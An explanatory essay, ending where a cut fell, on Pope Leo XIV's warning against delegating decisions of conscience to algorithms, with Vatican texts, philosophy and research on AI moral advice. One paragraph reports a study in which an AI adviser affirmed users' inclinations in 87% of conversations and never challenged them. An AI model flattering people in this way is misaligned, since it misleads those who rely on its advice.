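# Pope Leo XIV's warning against delegating human decisions to algorithms

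## What the Pope said on 16 September 2026

Pope Leo XIV, who has led the Catholic Church since May 2025, warned on 16 September 2026 that people risk getting used to handing algorithms decisions that belong to human conscience alone. An algorithm is strictly a procedure that a computer follows to turn data into a result, but the Pope uses the word for automated systems in general, including artificial intelligence (AI). His warning was only part of one sentence in a short talk on another subject. But it concerns systems that courts, employers, banks, welfare offices and armies already use, and it came four months after he published a very long letter on AI, the encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

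### One sentence in a talk about community

Leo spoke at a general audience in St Peter's Square. A general audience is a weekly public meeting, usually held on a Wednesday, where the pope gives pilgrims a short teaching talk. These meetings follow a set order. On 2 September, Leo gave his talk in Italian, summarised it in several languages, greeted the groups present and ended with the Lord's Prayer and a blessing, according to the Vatican press office's *General Audience, 02.09.2026* (2026).

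The talk of 16 September was part of a series on the documents of the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. Leo had reached *Gaudium et Spes*, the Council's document on the Church in the modern world, that month, and this was his third talk on it. *Full text* (2026), published by the Catholic news agency OSV News, prints the talk under its official title, "The human community". It covers paragraphs 23 to 32 of the document.

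Leo began by recalling that the Council had observed that people depend on one another more and more, and had said this dependence should deepen into a communion of persons who respect each other's dignity. He said both points have become more urgent. He then addressed technology in a sentence that has two halves in the English version, which the Catholic Standard published as *Text of Pope Leo's Sept. 16 general audience* (2026).

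In the first half of his talk, the Pope says that technical development, mass and social media, and the growing use of AI are "breaking down barriers and bridging distances". This is real praise, because the talk is about humanity becoming one community, and bringing distant people into contact serves that goal.

The other half contains two complaints. The Pope said that relationships "are tending to become less and less personal, more virtual", a trend he believes is already under way. He spoke only of a risk that people will become accustomed to "delegating to algorithms decisions that are the sole preserve of the human ...". His emphasis is on the habit, because a person who hands over a decision once, in a hurry or by mistake, can regret it, but someone used to doing so may no longer notice that there was anything to decide.

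As a remedy, he said in the next sentence that the Christian community wants to help give social relationships "real substance and personal depth". He proposed no law or technical rule. The remedy addresses his complaint about relationships much more directly than his complaint about decisions.

Since Leo gives these talks in Italian, the Italian wording is closer to what the crowd heard. Sky TG24's *AI, Papa* (2026) quotes him on decisions that "spettano solo alla coscienza umana". The verb *spettare* means to fall to someone, as a duty or a right does, so *spetta a te* means "it's up to you". The English "sole preserve" suggests an area that machines should stay out of, while the Italian emphasizes the person whose job it is to decide. The difference is small, but the Italian better suits a warning about habit, because it implies that a person who delegates the decision is neglecting a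 task. Taken strictly, both "sole" and "solo" rule out sharing the decision with a machine.

That sentence takes up about seventy of the talk's roughly eight hundred words. In the rest, Leo spoke of God's wish that humanity live as one family, how persons and societies can flourish only together, and the diversity of peoples, which he called a resource and not a threat. He repeated the Council's definition of the common good as the conditions that let groups and individuals reach their own fulfilment. He then discussed the practical consequences the bishops had drawn, which are respect for the person, love of adversaries, equality, and shared responsibility in place of individualism. The discussion of respect for the person includes a long list of wrongs, among them murder, genocide, abortion, euthanasia, slavery and work that treats people as tools for profit. He did not return to AI, though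 near the end he named three criteria for judging social and political projects that could also be applied to an automated system: the dignity of the person, social justice and free participation.

### How the warning became a ban

English-language Catholic reporters gave the talk's topics the same relative weight as the Pope did. *Pope Leo urges unity as 'human community' amid AI, division* (Cardiel, 2026) opened with diversity and conflict. *Pope Leo warns technology cannot replace the value of human relationships* (Peterson, 2026) opened with the idea of a single human community and discussed AI as a threat to personal relationships.

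Italian coverage led with the algorithms and turned the warning into an order. Sky TG24 ran a headline in which Leo says "Mai delegare" (never delegate). The article opens with a command in quotation marks that does not occur in the talk, although a few lines later it gives the actual sentence, including its mention of risk. The headline also replaces "human conscience" with "man", which changes a remark about one human faculty into one about humans against machines. The Catholic weekly Famiglia Cristiana, in *Papa Leone* (2026), used "Non delegare" (do not delegate).

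A report from the Hungarian news agency MTI, which Ancsy (2026) posted as *XIV. Leó pápa*, went further, with a headline in which the Pope says that such decisions cannot be left to algorithms. The text gives the warning about habit correctly, but then attributes to him the view that machine thinking numbs people to crimes against life, from murder and genocide to abortion and euthanasia. The English text includes that list of crimes, which comes from *Gaudium et Spes* 27, but does not connect it with machines. Leo may have said something similar in a greeting to another language group, since the English version includes only the English greeting. More likely, the agency merged two separate parts of the talk.

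These changes matter because a ban has to specify what it forbids, and on 16 September Leo did not specify which decisions people must never delegate. He mentioned no judge, employer, doctor or soldier. He also did not explain whether a decision is delegated only when the machine has the last word, or also when a person routinely goes along with it. His statement may also be circular. If decisions of conscience are defined as the ones nobody may hand over, the statement is true but does not help a loan officer judge whether hers is one of them. Answering these questions requires more authoritative texts and an account of what the Church means by conscience.

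### An audience talk and an encyclical

Catholics do not owe every papal statement the same assent. *Lumen Gentium* (1964), the Second Vatican Council's constitution on the Church, lists three signs of how strongly a pope means to commit himself to a teaching: the kind of document, how often he repeats the teaching, and his manner of speaking. A general audience talk ranks low among papal documents. Popes use these talks to explain existing teaching to a mixed crowd and seldom to settle disputed questions. An encyclical, a formal teaching letter, ranks far higher, though popes do not ordinarily use one to define doctrine infallibly either.

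*Magnifica Humanitas*, on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI, is Leo's first encyclical. He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter responding to the industrial revolution (Omnes, *«Magnifica humanitas». Full text of the first encyclical of Leo XIV*, 2026). The Vatican released the new letter on 25 May, and the Pope attended the presentation in person. In his *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), he thanked the speakers and called their willingness to listen to one another despite their differences a sign of hope.

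TheWrap (2026) puts the encyclical's length at 42,300 words, about fifty times as long as the September talk. It covers much more than delegation. Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) lists among its themes the concentration of data and computing power in few hands, disinformation, and faster lethal decisions in war. Meghan Sullivan, who directs an ethics institute at the University of Notre Dame, told Axios just after the encyclical came out that people will probably remember it as one of the major documents in Catholic history. In the same article, the philosopher Mirela Oliva cautioned against reading it mainly as a rejection of AI.

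Leo had already raised the worry about habit in May. Four days after the release, he wrote on X that quick and simple help from AI makes life easier but can also encourage "excessive reliance", in a post that TheWrap reproduces.

Repetition gives the September sentence some of the weight its setting lacks. In the preceding weeks, Leo had also addressed, on 21 August, Catholic legislators meeting on human dignity and AI (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026) and, on 28 August, specialists in public administration (*Audience with members of the "Institut International des Sciences Administratives", 28.08.2026*, 2026).

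### What conscience means here

In Catholic teaching, conscience is a person's own judgment of what is right or wrong to do, and that person is responsible for it. In everyday English, the word mostly means a feeling, such as guilt after a lie. In the classic modern statement of the teaching, paragraph 16 of *Gaudium et Spes*, the bishops wrote that people find within themselves a law that they did not make and that calls them to love good and avoid evil. The bishops called conscience "the most secret core and sanctuary of a man", where he is alone with God.

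Two remarks in the same paragraph help explain Leo's sentence. The first is that conscience can be wrong, and that a person who errs through ignorance he could not help keeps his dignity. So a more accurate machine would not refute the claim that a decision belongs to conscience, because that claim cannot rest on accuracy. The second is that habitual sin can slowly make conscience almost blind. The bishops were not thinking of computers, but the loss they described is gradual and easy to miss, much like the one Leo warned of.

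Leo had discussed the same subject a week earlier, in his *General Audience* (2026) talk of 9 September on human dignity. Following the Council, he named intelligence, conscience and freedom as the three most significant expressions of that dignity. He said that people look for the truth with their intelligence, that a person gives "unity and meaning to his life" through conscience, and that freedom makes him "the responsible agent of his own decisions". He connected the three by saying that a person recognises the truth as truth in conscience, where freedom has its foundation.

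Someone who had heard that talk could take a fuller meaning from the phrase of 16 September than the newspapers gave it. A decision of conscience, in this sense, requires somebody to see what is right, act on it freely and answer for having done so. A choice can be difficult and have a lot at stake without meeting that description. Working out the load a bridge will bear is difficult, and lives depend on it, but an engineer who leaves the arithmetic to software has not handed over her conscience. Deciding whether to open the bridge when the numbers look doubtful is a decision of conscience.

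### Three degrees of delegation

How much of a decision can a person leave to a system before it is no longer hers? Suppose a school buys software that checks essays for cheating. The software might only mark suspicious passages, leaving the teacher to read the essay, talk to the pupil and make up her own mind. It might instead propose a finding of cheating and a mark of zero, which the teacher approves with a click. Or it could enter the zero and send the letter to the parents itself, with the teacher finding out afterwards.

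The differences between these arrangements are clear on paper but can disappear in practice. A teacher who receives thirty proposals a week may study the first few and approve the rest without studying them. Under the rules she still makes the decisions, but nobody has judged those pupils' cases. If an automated decision is one that takes effect without a human having judged the case, then these are automated decisions. The same can happen with advice when a teacher stops reading anything the software has not marked.

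Leo's phrase about becoming accustomed fits this slide better than it fits a school that openly puts software in charge. If he meant the slide, a formal sign-off does not address his worry and may even hide the problem. He could also have meant only the complete handover, and nothing in the talk rules that out.

The example also shows why it is hard to list the decisions that belong to conscience, because a single case can raise both technical and moral questions. Software may well be better than a tired teacher at the technical task of checking whether two passages match. Whether the pupil meant to deceive, and what she deserves if she did, is a moral question, but it is easy to treat a high similarity score as the answer to that too.

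### What he said in the following weeks

A week after the warning, in the *General Audience of 23 September 2026*, Leo discussed the value of human work and progress, drawing on paragraphs 33 to 39 of *Gaudium et Spes*. He recalled that men walked on the Moon less than four years after the Council closed. He rejected the idea that God and human beings are rivals, so that every advance in knowledge pushes God aside, and quoted the Council's view that human triumphs are a sign of God's grace. He still distinguished earthly progress from the growth of Christ's kingdom, but the talk is hard to reconcile with a picture of the Pope as an enemy of technology. The same day, The Catholic Herald's *Pope urges AI to serve the common good amid growing concerns* reported his appeal to a conference in Rome for innovation to serve human dignity.

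The Pope spoke more sharply in Paris on 25 September. At the Élysée Palace he called for education in ethical discernment and warned of a "paradise of machines", a phrase CNA quoted in its headline, *Pope Leo warns that AI is creating 'paradise of machines'* (2026). A few hours later he spoke at UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. *Pope Leo at UNESCO* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes his complaint that people attribute intelligence to computers while they struggle to recognise the dignity of persons "whose lives are judged according to the criterion of efficiency". The Tablet used that contrast in its headline, *At UNESCO, Pope Laments Paradox of Celebrating Artificial Intellegence* (2026).

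He went on to say that AI systems can correlate data but cannot answer questions about the meaning of life, because that meaning is "rooted in lived experience". He does not return to delegation in the passages Stanciuc quotes, but his remark about efficiency is relevant to delegation because many automated systems rank people by such measures.

Three days later his tone was calmer. He said concerns about AI "should be taken seriously" but that he was not in "panic mode", according to CNA's *Pope says concerns about AI 'should be taken seriously'* (2026). Catholic Culture's *Pope Leo calls for 'responsible and discerning approach' to AI, climate change* reports another September address in a similar tone.

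The statement that bears most directly on delegation came on 30 October, when Leo spoke to participants in a meeting organised by the Pontifical Academy for Life, a Vatican body concerned with the ethics of life and medicine. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* describes his listeners as scientists in the field. The Vatican published the Italian text as *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026).

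The third of his five considerations is that certain decisions must never be delegated. Headlines in September had attributed the word "never" to him six weeks before he used it. This time he also named the decisions, saying that those concerning human life, liberty and the use of force must always remain under human control that is "effective, informed and responsible". He gave the example of a person whose name appears on a list of suspects or in a border-control database, and who may then be reduced to a piece of data. He cited paragraphs 198 to 200 of *Magnifica Humanitas* in support, and urged the states that were to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision.

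Leo also said in the address that machines are tools, not persons, and that they do not experience anything or know from within what responsibility is. He opposed granting them legal personality because people who suffer harm could then find themselves confronting a faceless entity. He asked for independent supervision and clear accountability, so that people can examine and contest decisions about the development and use of AI, and obtain a remedy.

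This partly answers what he had left open. The list includes life, liberty and force but does not explicitly mention jobs, loans or school marks. The words "effective" and "informed" mean that delegating includes both letting a system decide alone and having a teacher who clicks to approve a mark without reading the essay.

In another respect, though, the October standard is looser than the September sentence, because a person can control a system without making each decision himself. A border officer who supervises a database, understands how it works and can overrule it has effective and informed control, but he may never have judged the case of a particular traveller it flagged. His supervision may be enough if the decision about that traveller only has to stay under responsible human control, but it is not enough if the decision falls to conscience alone. Leo has used both formulas and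 has not said which one governs.

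## Why the Pope holds that a machine cannot decide for conscience

Leo's two formulas, decisions that belong to conscience alone and decisions that must stay under responsible human control, rest on the same view of what a machine lacks. Leo XIV explains that view in *Magnifica Humanitas*, though not in one place. Paragraphs 97 to 99 open his discussion of AI, and paragraph 198 comes much later, in a passage on weapons. Read together, they give roughly this argument:

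1. AI systems imitate certain functions of human intelligence, often with more speed and computing power than people have. But they have no body, undergo no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work or responsibility means. Leo writes this in paragraph 99.
2. They have no moral conscience. They do not judge good and evil, grasp the ultimate meaning of a situation or bear responsibility for what follows. This is also in paragraph 99.
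3. Moral judgment is more than calculation, because it involves conscience, personal responsibility and recognising the other as a person. This comes from paragraph 198.
4. So an AI system cannot make a moral judgment, even if its output matches what a good judge would have said. Leo does not write this sentence, but it follows from paragraphs 99 and 198.
5. Some decisions require a moral judgment and not only an acceptable result. Leo assumes this without stating it.
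6. So people have to make those decisions themselves. In paragraph 97 Leo says he wants human intelligence, "with its conscience and freedom", always to guide technical innovations and determine their use and limits.

Leo states his conclusion first, as the aim of his whole discussion of AI, and then gives his reasons. His argument depends heavily on the unstated assumption that the decisions at issue require a conscience. Nobody minds that a letter-sorting machine has no conscience, because sorting letters does not require one. To apply the argument, a person needs to know which decisions require a conscience.

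The encyclical has no general test for which decisions need a moral judgment. Leo comes closest in paragraph 198, where he concludes that nobody may entrust "lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions" to artificial systems. He is writing about war, but the phrase applies more widely and, taken literally, covers too much. A car's automatic brake acts in a fraction of a second, with effects that may be impossible to undo, yet few people would want to remove it for the sake of the driver's conscience. Whether a decision is irreversible depends on what is at stake, which is a separate question from whether it needs a moral judgment.

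### Where the premises come from

Most of this reasoning predates Leo. In a footnote to paragraph 97, he lists earlier Vatican texts on AI, including three by his predecessor, Pope Francis, and one by two Vatican departments.

The earliest of Francis's three texts is *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023), his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024. Francis wrote that AI systems "can only imitate or reproduce certain functions of human intelligence", which Leo repeats almost word for word. Francis also wrote that autonomous weapons "can never be morally responsible subjects", and that the human capacity for moral judgment is more than a complex collection of algorithms. Leo's sentence about calculation is a shorter version of that last remark.

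Six months later, Francis distinguished choosing from deciding in an address to the G7 leaders. In *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia*, Francis (2024) said that a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings also choose, but "in their hearts are capable of deciding", which requires practical wisdom, the *phronesis* of Greek philosophy. He concluded that decision-making "must always be left to the human person". Yet two sentences later he asked for "proper human control over the choices made by artificial intelligence programs", assuming that the programs would keep making choices. Francis's address therefore already contained the ambiguity between Leo's two formulas.

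The fullest statement is the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (January 2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence. Alexander Filipović, a social ethicist at the University of Vienna, describes it as a summary of what popes and Vatican offices had been saying for several years (Filipović, in *Antiqua et nova*, gives the views as his own). The note also provides the theory of intelligence that the other texts assume. It argues that AI researchers define intelligence by function, so a system is intelligent if it produces appropriate responses, however it arrives at them. It gives the example of the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell its behaviour from a human's.

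The note contrasts this with the view of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who distinguished *ratio*, step-by-step reasoning, from *intellectus*, the inward grasp of a truth. Aquinas treated them as two modes of one intelligence. The note adds that this intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, and develops over a lifetime through experiences such as illness, friendship and reconciliation. Therefore, only a human being is a moral agent, someone who decides freely and accepts the consequences. People who use AI and follow its results remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it.

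Leo kept almost all of this, but where the Vatican had written in its note that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", he drops the word "currently" in paragraph 99. The note treated recognising another person's uniqueness as part of empathy, while Leo makes recognising the other as a person part of moral judgment. He also challenges the idea of "artificial moral agents" by name. Francis and the Vatican had described complex systems as hard to understand. Leo makes the stronger claim that basic facts about their inner workings are unknown, which creates a problem for his own argument.

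### Worse judgment, or the wrong kind of thing

Paragraph 198 begins with people who talk as if machines could tell right from wrong "with greater consistency than a human being", which is a claim about the quality of a machine's judgments. Leo's reply concerns the nature of moral judgment, which he says is not calculation. He never says whether the machine would be more consistent.

His argument can therefore mean two things, which the Vatican texts tend not to distinguish. One is that machines judge moral questions less accurately than people do, which evidence could settle. The other is a claim about conscience, that a machine's output is not a moral judgment at all, even when the answer is right.

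Suppose a hospital has one free bed in intensive care and two patients who need it. The duty doctor normally chooses between them. The hospital tries software that ranks the patients, and a year later a panel of senior doctors and ethicists reviews a hundred such cases with all the facts. The panel agrees with the doctors in eighty cases and with the software in ninety-five. Anyone who had said that machines judge worse would have to concede the point, at least for this hospital.

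The hospital then lets the software allocate the bed, and the family of a patient who did not get it asks who decided that their mother should wait. Before, a doctor could have said that she had decided, that she had seen both patients and knew what she was refusing one of them, and that she took responsibility for it. Now nobody can give that answer. The software's ninety-five good decisions do not change this, and the family's complaint would be equally well founded if the software had made sixty or a hundred.

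Studies of a system's accuracy or bias neither support nor refute the Pope's claim that a machine cannot decide for conscience. Findings of bias or error are good reasons not to use a system, but they would not apply to a better one.

In this example, though, leaving the choice to doctors means fifteen more wrong decisions in every hundred, and Leo does not say how many such mistakes would be acceptable to keep the decision human. The doctor could look at the ranking and then decide, but when she and the software disagree, the software is more often right. Unless she can tell which cases are the exceptions, she would do best, by the panel's standard, if she never overruled it. Her approval would then not change the outcomes, and its value would be in giving the family someone who answers for the decision.

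Researchers who test AI systems draw a related distinction. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) contrasts moral performance, or producing acceptable answers, with moral competence, or producing them for the right reasons. It credits the contrast to Haas and colleagues, who warn of a "facsimile problem" in which a model may imitate the surface of moral reasoning without stable commitments underneath. Competence in this sense is more than accuracy but less than conscience as Leo describes it, because a system could pass every test of its reasons and still not be accountable to the family.

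### How readers rate AI moral advice

The evidence on accuracy has been moving against the Pope for some time. Several research teams have asked people to compare moral advice from an AI model with advice from a human, often without telling them which was which.

An early example is *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), in which Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked a representative sample of 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations more highly. However, university students wrote the human evaluations, so they were fairly easy to surpass.

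Later studies raised the standard of comparison by using Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared his advice with that of a newer model, GPT-4o. Nine hundred people rated advice on fifty dilemmas and judged the model's more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American that people should take such findings with a grain of salt because the column's questions are so hard.

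Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) made the most careful of these comparisons in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*. Because GPT-4o's training data might overlap in time with the columns Dillion and colleagues had used, they chose twenty dilemmas the newspaper published after GPT-4's release. They gave the model one of Appiah's replies as a sample of his style. They also recruited people who might be harder to impress. Their 187 participants were 69 business students, 100 members of the public and a panel of 18 academics and clergy, including four pastors and a rabbi.

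Some participants rated the usefulness of single pieces of advice from one to seven, without knowing the source. Appiah's and the model's scores differed by about a tenth of a point, which is too small to be meaningful. Others compared both answers to a dilemma and chose the model's as more useful 57 per cent of the time. The preference was clearest among the public, at about 60 per cent. The experts chose the model's answer 55.5 per cent of the time, but only eleven of them did this task, so their result could easily be chance.

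A second experiment, with 642 people, measured how much the label matters:

| What participants saw | Share of choices favouring AI |
|---|---|
| Only the dilemma, before any advice | 27.4% |
| Both answers, with the sources named | 46.8% |
| Both answers, with the sources hidden | 53.7% |

Meincke and colleagues note that part of the rise from 27 to 47 per cent may come from a change in the question. People who had seen no advice said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which answer was more useful. This change does not affect the gap between named and hidden sources, which shows that people rate advice lower when they know a machine produced it.

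A defender of the Pope can reply that ratings measure how good advice seems. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a response to Aharoni and colleagues, attributes the high scores to language models' writing style. Meincke and colleagues reduced this worry by matching Appiah's style, but they say they still could not separate the substance of the advice from its delivery.

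Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) provide better support for the reply in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, an experiment with live conversations. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of it they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the AI adviser much more rational and trustworthy than the human one. The AI was also more flattering, affirming what the person was inclined to do in 87 per cent of conversations, against 47 per cent for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. People who felt that their adviser, human or AI, agreed with them also thought it less manipulative.

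Maier and colleagues also put the donation question directly to the model twenty times, and each time it gave the whole £97 to charity. In the conversations where it suggested a figure, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. It had adjusted to the person it was talking to. Whether this was tact or telling people what they wanted to hear, a high rating is weak evidence that the advice was right. The donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

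Tests that do not depend on readers' approval have had mixed results. Matthew Grizzard and his team compared the predictions of two older OpenAI models with the average moral ratings that 940 people gave to sixty situations. The predictions tended to rise and fall with the ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the situations, according to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026). The study measured how well the models predict average opinion, which can differ from what is right, and both models are now well out of date. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) argues that papers reporting poor moral reasoning have overstated their results, partly because their tests did not draw out the full analysis that models can give.

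All the comparisons with Appiah share a weakness, because they use letters to an advice column, whose writers have already noticed a moral problem and picked out the facts. In the hospital, somebody first has to notice the problem. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise most tests for presenting ready-made scenarios of this kind, with the moral features already marked. The paper proposes testing five abilities separately, beginning with identifying what is morally relevant and ending with recognising when information is missing.

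Even so, the claim that machines judge worse is a poor basis for a lasting rule. The models in most of these studies are two or three years old, and readers already rated them about as highly as a distinguished ethicist. These results don't refute the claim about conscience, and Meincke and colleagues accept one of its premises. They write that "AI lacks consciousness, personal experience, and material interests", and find it paradoxical that its advice can still be sound. Leo would see no paradox, since giving sound advice is different from making a moral judgment.

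### Deferring to rules and experts

People handed moral questions to others long before computers existed. A nurse follows a confidentiality code without rethinking it every shift, and hospitals have ethics committees. The Second Vatican Council told Catholics to attend carefully to the Church's teaching when forming their consciences. If all this is compatible with conscience, why would it be wrong to follow software that gives good answers?

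Some philosophers see nothing wrong with using AI to guide moral decisions. *Limitations of Computational Morality* describes a debate in which Julian Savulescu and Hannah Maslen discuss using AI to make up for the limits of human psychology, and Blanca Rodríguez-López and Jon Rueda defend the idea of an artificial moral expert. Sven Nyholm is more doubtful, because he thinks people can more easily use AI to act as if they had some special intelligence than to become more intelligent. Applied to morals, this means that a person who follows good advice all her life may behave well without becoming a better judge, which is close to Leo's point.

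The best answer on the Pope's behalf is that the older kinds of deference always lead back to a person. A committee has members who can explain themselves and change their minds, a code has drafters, and an expert has a conscience and can be ashamed of bad advice.

An early program called MedEthEx shows how weak that link can become. A medical ethicist trained it by working through cases, scoring each possible response against four duties, including respect for autonomy and justice, and choosing the right response. The program then derived a rule that fitted her choices. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* observes that it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, so it offered a prediction of one ethicist's advice. A doctor who followed it was still deferring to a human expert, though one who had never heard of the patient, whereas a language model's advice does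 not come from any single expert.

Because ethicists disagree, choosing whom to follow is also a moral choice. A person can ask an adviser which adviser to trust, but at some point she has to use her own judgment about whom to trust. So deferring to an adviser, or to software, never removes conscience altogether.

This answer saves the argument but narrows it. The argument now rules out letting a system settle a moral question when nobody takes responsibility for the result, but it still allows a person to rely heavily on a system if she has good reason to trust it, has examined its reasons, and is ready to take the blame for its mistakes. That is much closer to the human control Leo asked for in October than to the "sole preserve" of September. It also assumes that people examine the reasons. In an experiment on whether to sacrifice one life to save five, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments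 with or without justification* (2025) found that the advice swayed people even when it came without an argument.

### Could a machine understand?

Leo writes in paragraph 99 that AI systems "do not understand what they produce", because they lack the affective, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. Many philosophers would reject this. Functionalists define a mental state by its role, meaning how it relates to inputs, outputs and other mental states. Hilary Putnam, who gave functionalism its classic form in the 1960s and later abandoned it, held that pain depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Daniel Dennett argued that comprehension is built from many small abilities, none of which amounts to comprehension by itself. If they are right, a suitably organised machine would understand, and lacking a body or childhood would not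 by itself prevent it.

The Vatican note rejects functional definitions of intelligence as reductive, but this does not settle the disagreement. The philosopher John Searle made a better-known objection in 1980, when he imagined a man in a room answering questions in Chinese by following rules for handling the symbols. The man's answers are perfect, although he understands no Chinese. Functionalists usually reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system, of which the man is only one part. Neither side has persuaded the other in more than forty years.

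Experiments may help more than thought experiments here, since even a functionalist would require a machine to have the relevant functions. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) tested thirteen language models on moral dilemmas and proposed that they engage in "moral ventriloquism": training has given them the vocabulary of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally produces it. Some models justified their choices with high-minded reasons that did not match those choices. All were almost mechanically consistent from one dilemma to the next, in a way people are not. The consistency that Leo mentions in paragraph 198 may therefore come from a fixed way of talking. But people also find noble reasons for choices they made on other grounds, and a later model might not show the mismatch between reasons and choices.

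The Pope's argument is safer if it rests less on understanding and more on responsibility. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) shows that whether a model has moral competence depends on how the term is defined. If moral competence requires evaluation, motivation, responsibility and concern for others, then current language models do not have it. A functionalist could accept that conclusion. Software that allocates a hospital bed cannot lose its licence, lose sleep over the patient it refused or sincerely apologise to her family, and people can see this without first settling what understanding is.

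The drawback is that part of the argument then depends on present facts about machines. A functionalist can imagine a future system that cares what happens to its patients and changes when they blame it. Leo would deny that even this system was a moral agent, but he would need his theology to justify the denial. The Vatican holds that people have dignity because God created them in his image, not because of what they can do, so an unconscious patient has it in full. On that view, no set of abilities could make a machine a person. A reader who does not share this belief does not have that reason to deny that the future system is a moral agent.

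### What nobody knows about AI

Paragraph 98 complicates the argument, because Leo XIV warns there that anything said about AI may soon be out of date and that even its designers understand little of how it works. He writes that developers "cultivate" current systems more than they build them, so the internal representations and computational processes remain unknown. Yet in the next paragraph he says without qualification that these systems feel no joy or pain, do not judge good and evil, and do not understand what they produce. It is unclear how he can know what these systems lack if even their designers understand so little about them.

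Leo can make some of the claims on his list without looking inside a language model. It clearly has no body or childhood and has never lost a friend, and whether it bears responsibility depends as much on law and custom as on its circuits. But whether it feels or understands anything seems to depend at least partly on what happens inside it, and on that question paragraph 98 justifies less confidence than Leo shows.

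Leo could resolve this difficulty in two ways. He could say that no discovery about computation would matter, because conscience is where a person is alone with God. That position is consistent, but the encyclical is addressed to all people of good will, and many of them do not share the premise. Or he could treat ignorance of how these systems work as a reason for caution, since a hospital that cannot find out how a system ranks patients should not let it decide who gets a bed. This second argument requires no theology or theory of mind, but it is provisional and would weaken as researchers learned to understand what happens inside the systems. Leo partly makes this argument when he calls in the same paragraph for deeper scientific research alongside moral discernment.

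### The concession in paragraph 198

Leo rejects artificial moral agents but says it is still just as important to instil "values and sound judgment" in AI systems as far as possible. Francis had already called for an ethics of algorithms, but Leo gives AI a more definite role. He hopes that AI systems can set appropriate boundaries and contribute to a "moral ecosystem" in which people can better listen to their own consciences.

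"Sound judgment" is an odd phrase for a machine that, according to paragraph 99, does not judge good and evil. The passage makes sense if Leo means that some systems give better answers than others, and that the difference matters to the people who receive them. On this reading, he does not need to claim that machines must always give worse moral answers than people. He also gives developers a reason to improve their systems, although in paragraph 107 he worries about who will choose the values.

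He describes the role of an adviser who helps a person think and then leaves the decision to her. A good adviser sometimes has to tell people they are about to do something wrong. In the conversations that Maier and colleagues recorded, the human advisers openly challenged the other person about 3% of the time, and the AI never did.

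## Predicting whether an offender will reoffend

Criminal courts have used statistical predictions for decades, so researchers have had time to study what judges do with them. In his speech to the G7 leaders in June 2024, Pope Francis described programs that help a judge decide whether to grant a prisoner home confinement by predicting whether that person will commit the same crime again. He said such a program works from set categories, such as the type of offence and behaviour in prison, and may also have access to data on ethnic origin, education and credit rating. He added that even an unpaid parking fine from years earlier could affect the outcome.

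Francis worried that prejudices in the data would carry over into the prediction. He also said that people are always developing and can surprise us, which a machine cannot take into account. He was more guarded about delegation, saying that the method "sometimes risks de facto delegating to a machine the last word". The judge still signs the order, so the delegation he feared would happen in practice, not in law. The G7 leaders acknowledged in their final statement that algorithms predicting reoffending could affect justice systems, according to PBS's *Pope Francis will be first pontiff to address G7 summit*.

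### The argument from mercy

Leo XIV gives a further reason for caution in paragraph 102 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, where he warns that people may fully delegate sensitive decisions to automated systems, which know nothing of compassion, mercy, forgiveness or "the hope that people are able to change". He is quoting, in footnote 125, a speech Francis gave to technologists and theologians at the Minerva Dialogues in March 2023 (Francis, 2023). Francis was discussing "social and economic decision-making", and Leo lists employment, credit, public services and reputation, so neither was writing about courts. Leo named decisions about liberty only in his address of October 2026.

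Leo also changed the point of the quotation. Francis had said that we cannot allow algorithms to exclude mercy. That is a rule for whoever uses them, and a court could follow it by keeping a judge who is free to be merciful. Leo's version describes what the systems themselves lack, which the court cannot change by keeping a judge or by doing anything else.

In paragraph 128, Leo writes that for an algorithm an error is a flaw to correct, but for a person it can lead to profound change. He concludes that a person's future "is not calculable" because it depends on freedom, God's grace and relationships.

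The remark about calculation is weaker than it sounds as an objection to risk scores. A score of 60 per cent means that about six in ten people with similar records got into trouble again, which is compatible with all of them having acted freely. It does not show what a particular man will do, so it would be a mistake to treat him as though he were already one of the six.

Mercy is the better objection. A judge can accept the estimate as accurate and still give the man another chance, and no prediction can settle whether she should. In the 2023 speech Pope Francis said that people should not use a person's past behaviour to deny him the opportunity to change. Taken strictly, this means much ordinary sentencing is also wrong, even without a computer, since judges routinely give longer sentences to people with earlier convictions.

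### How a risk score is built

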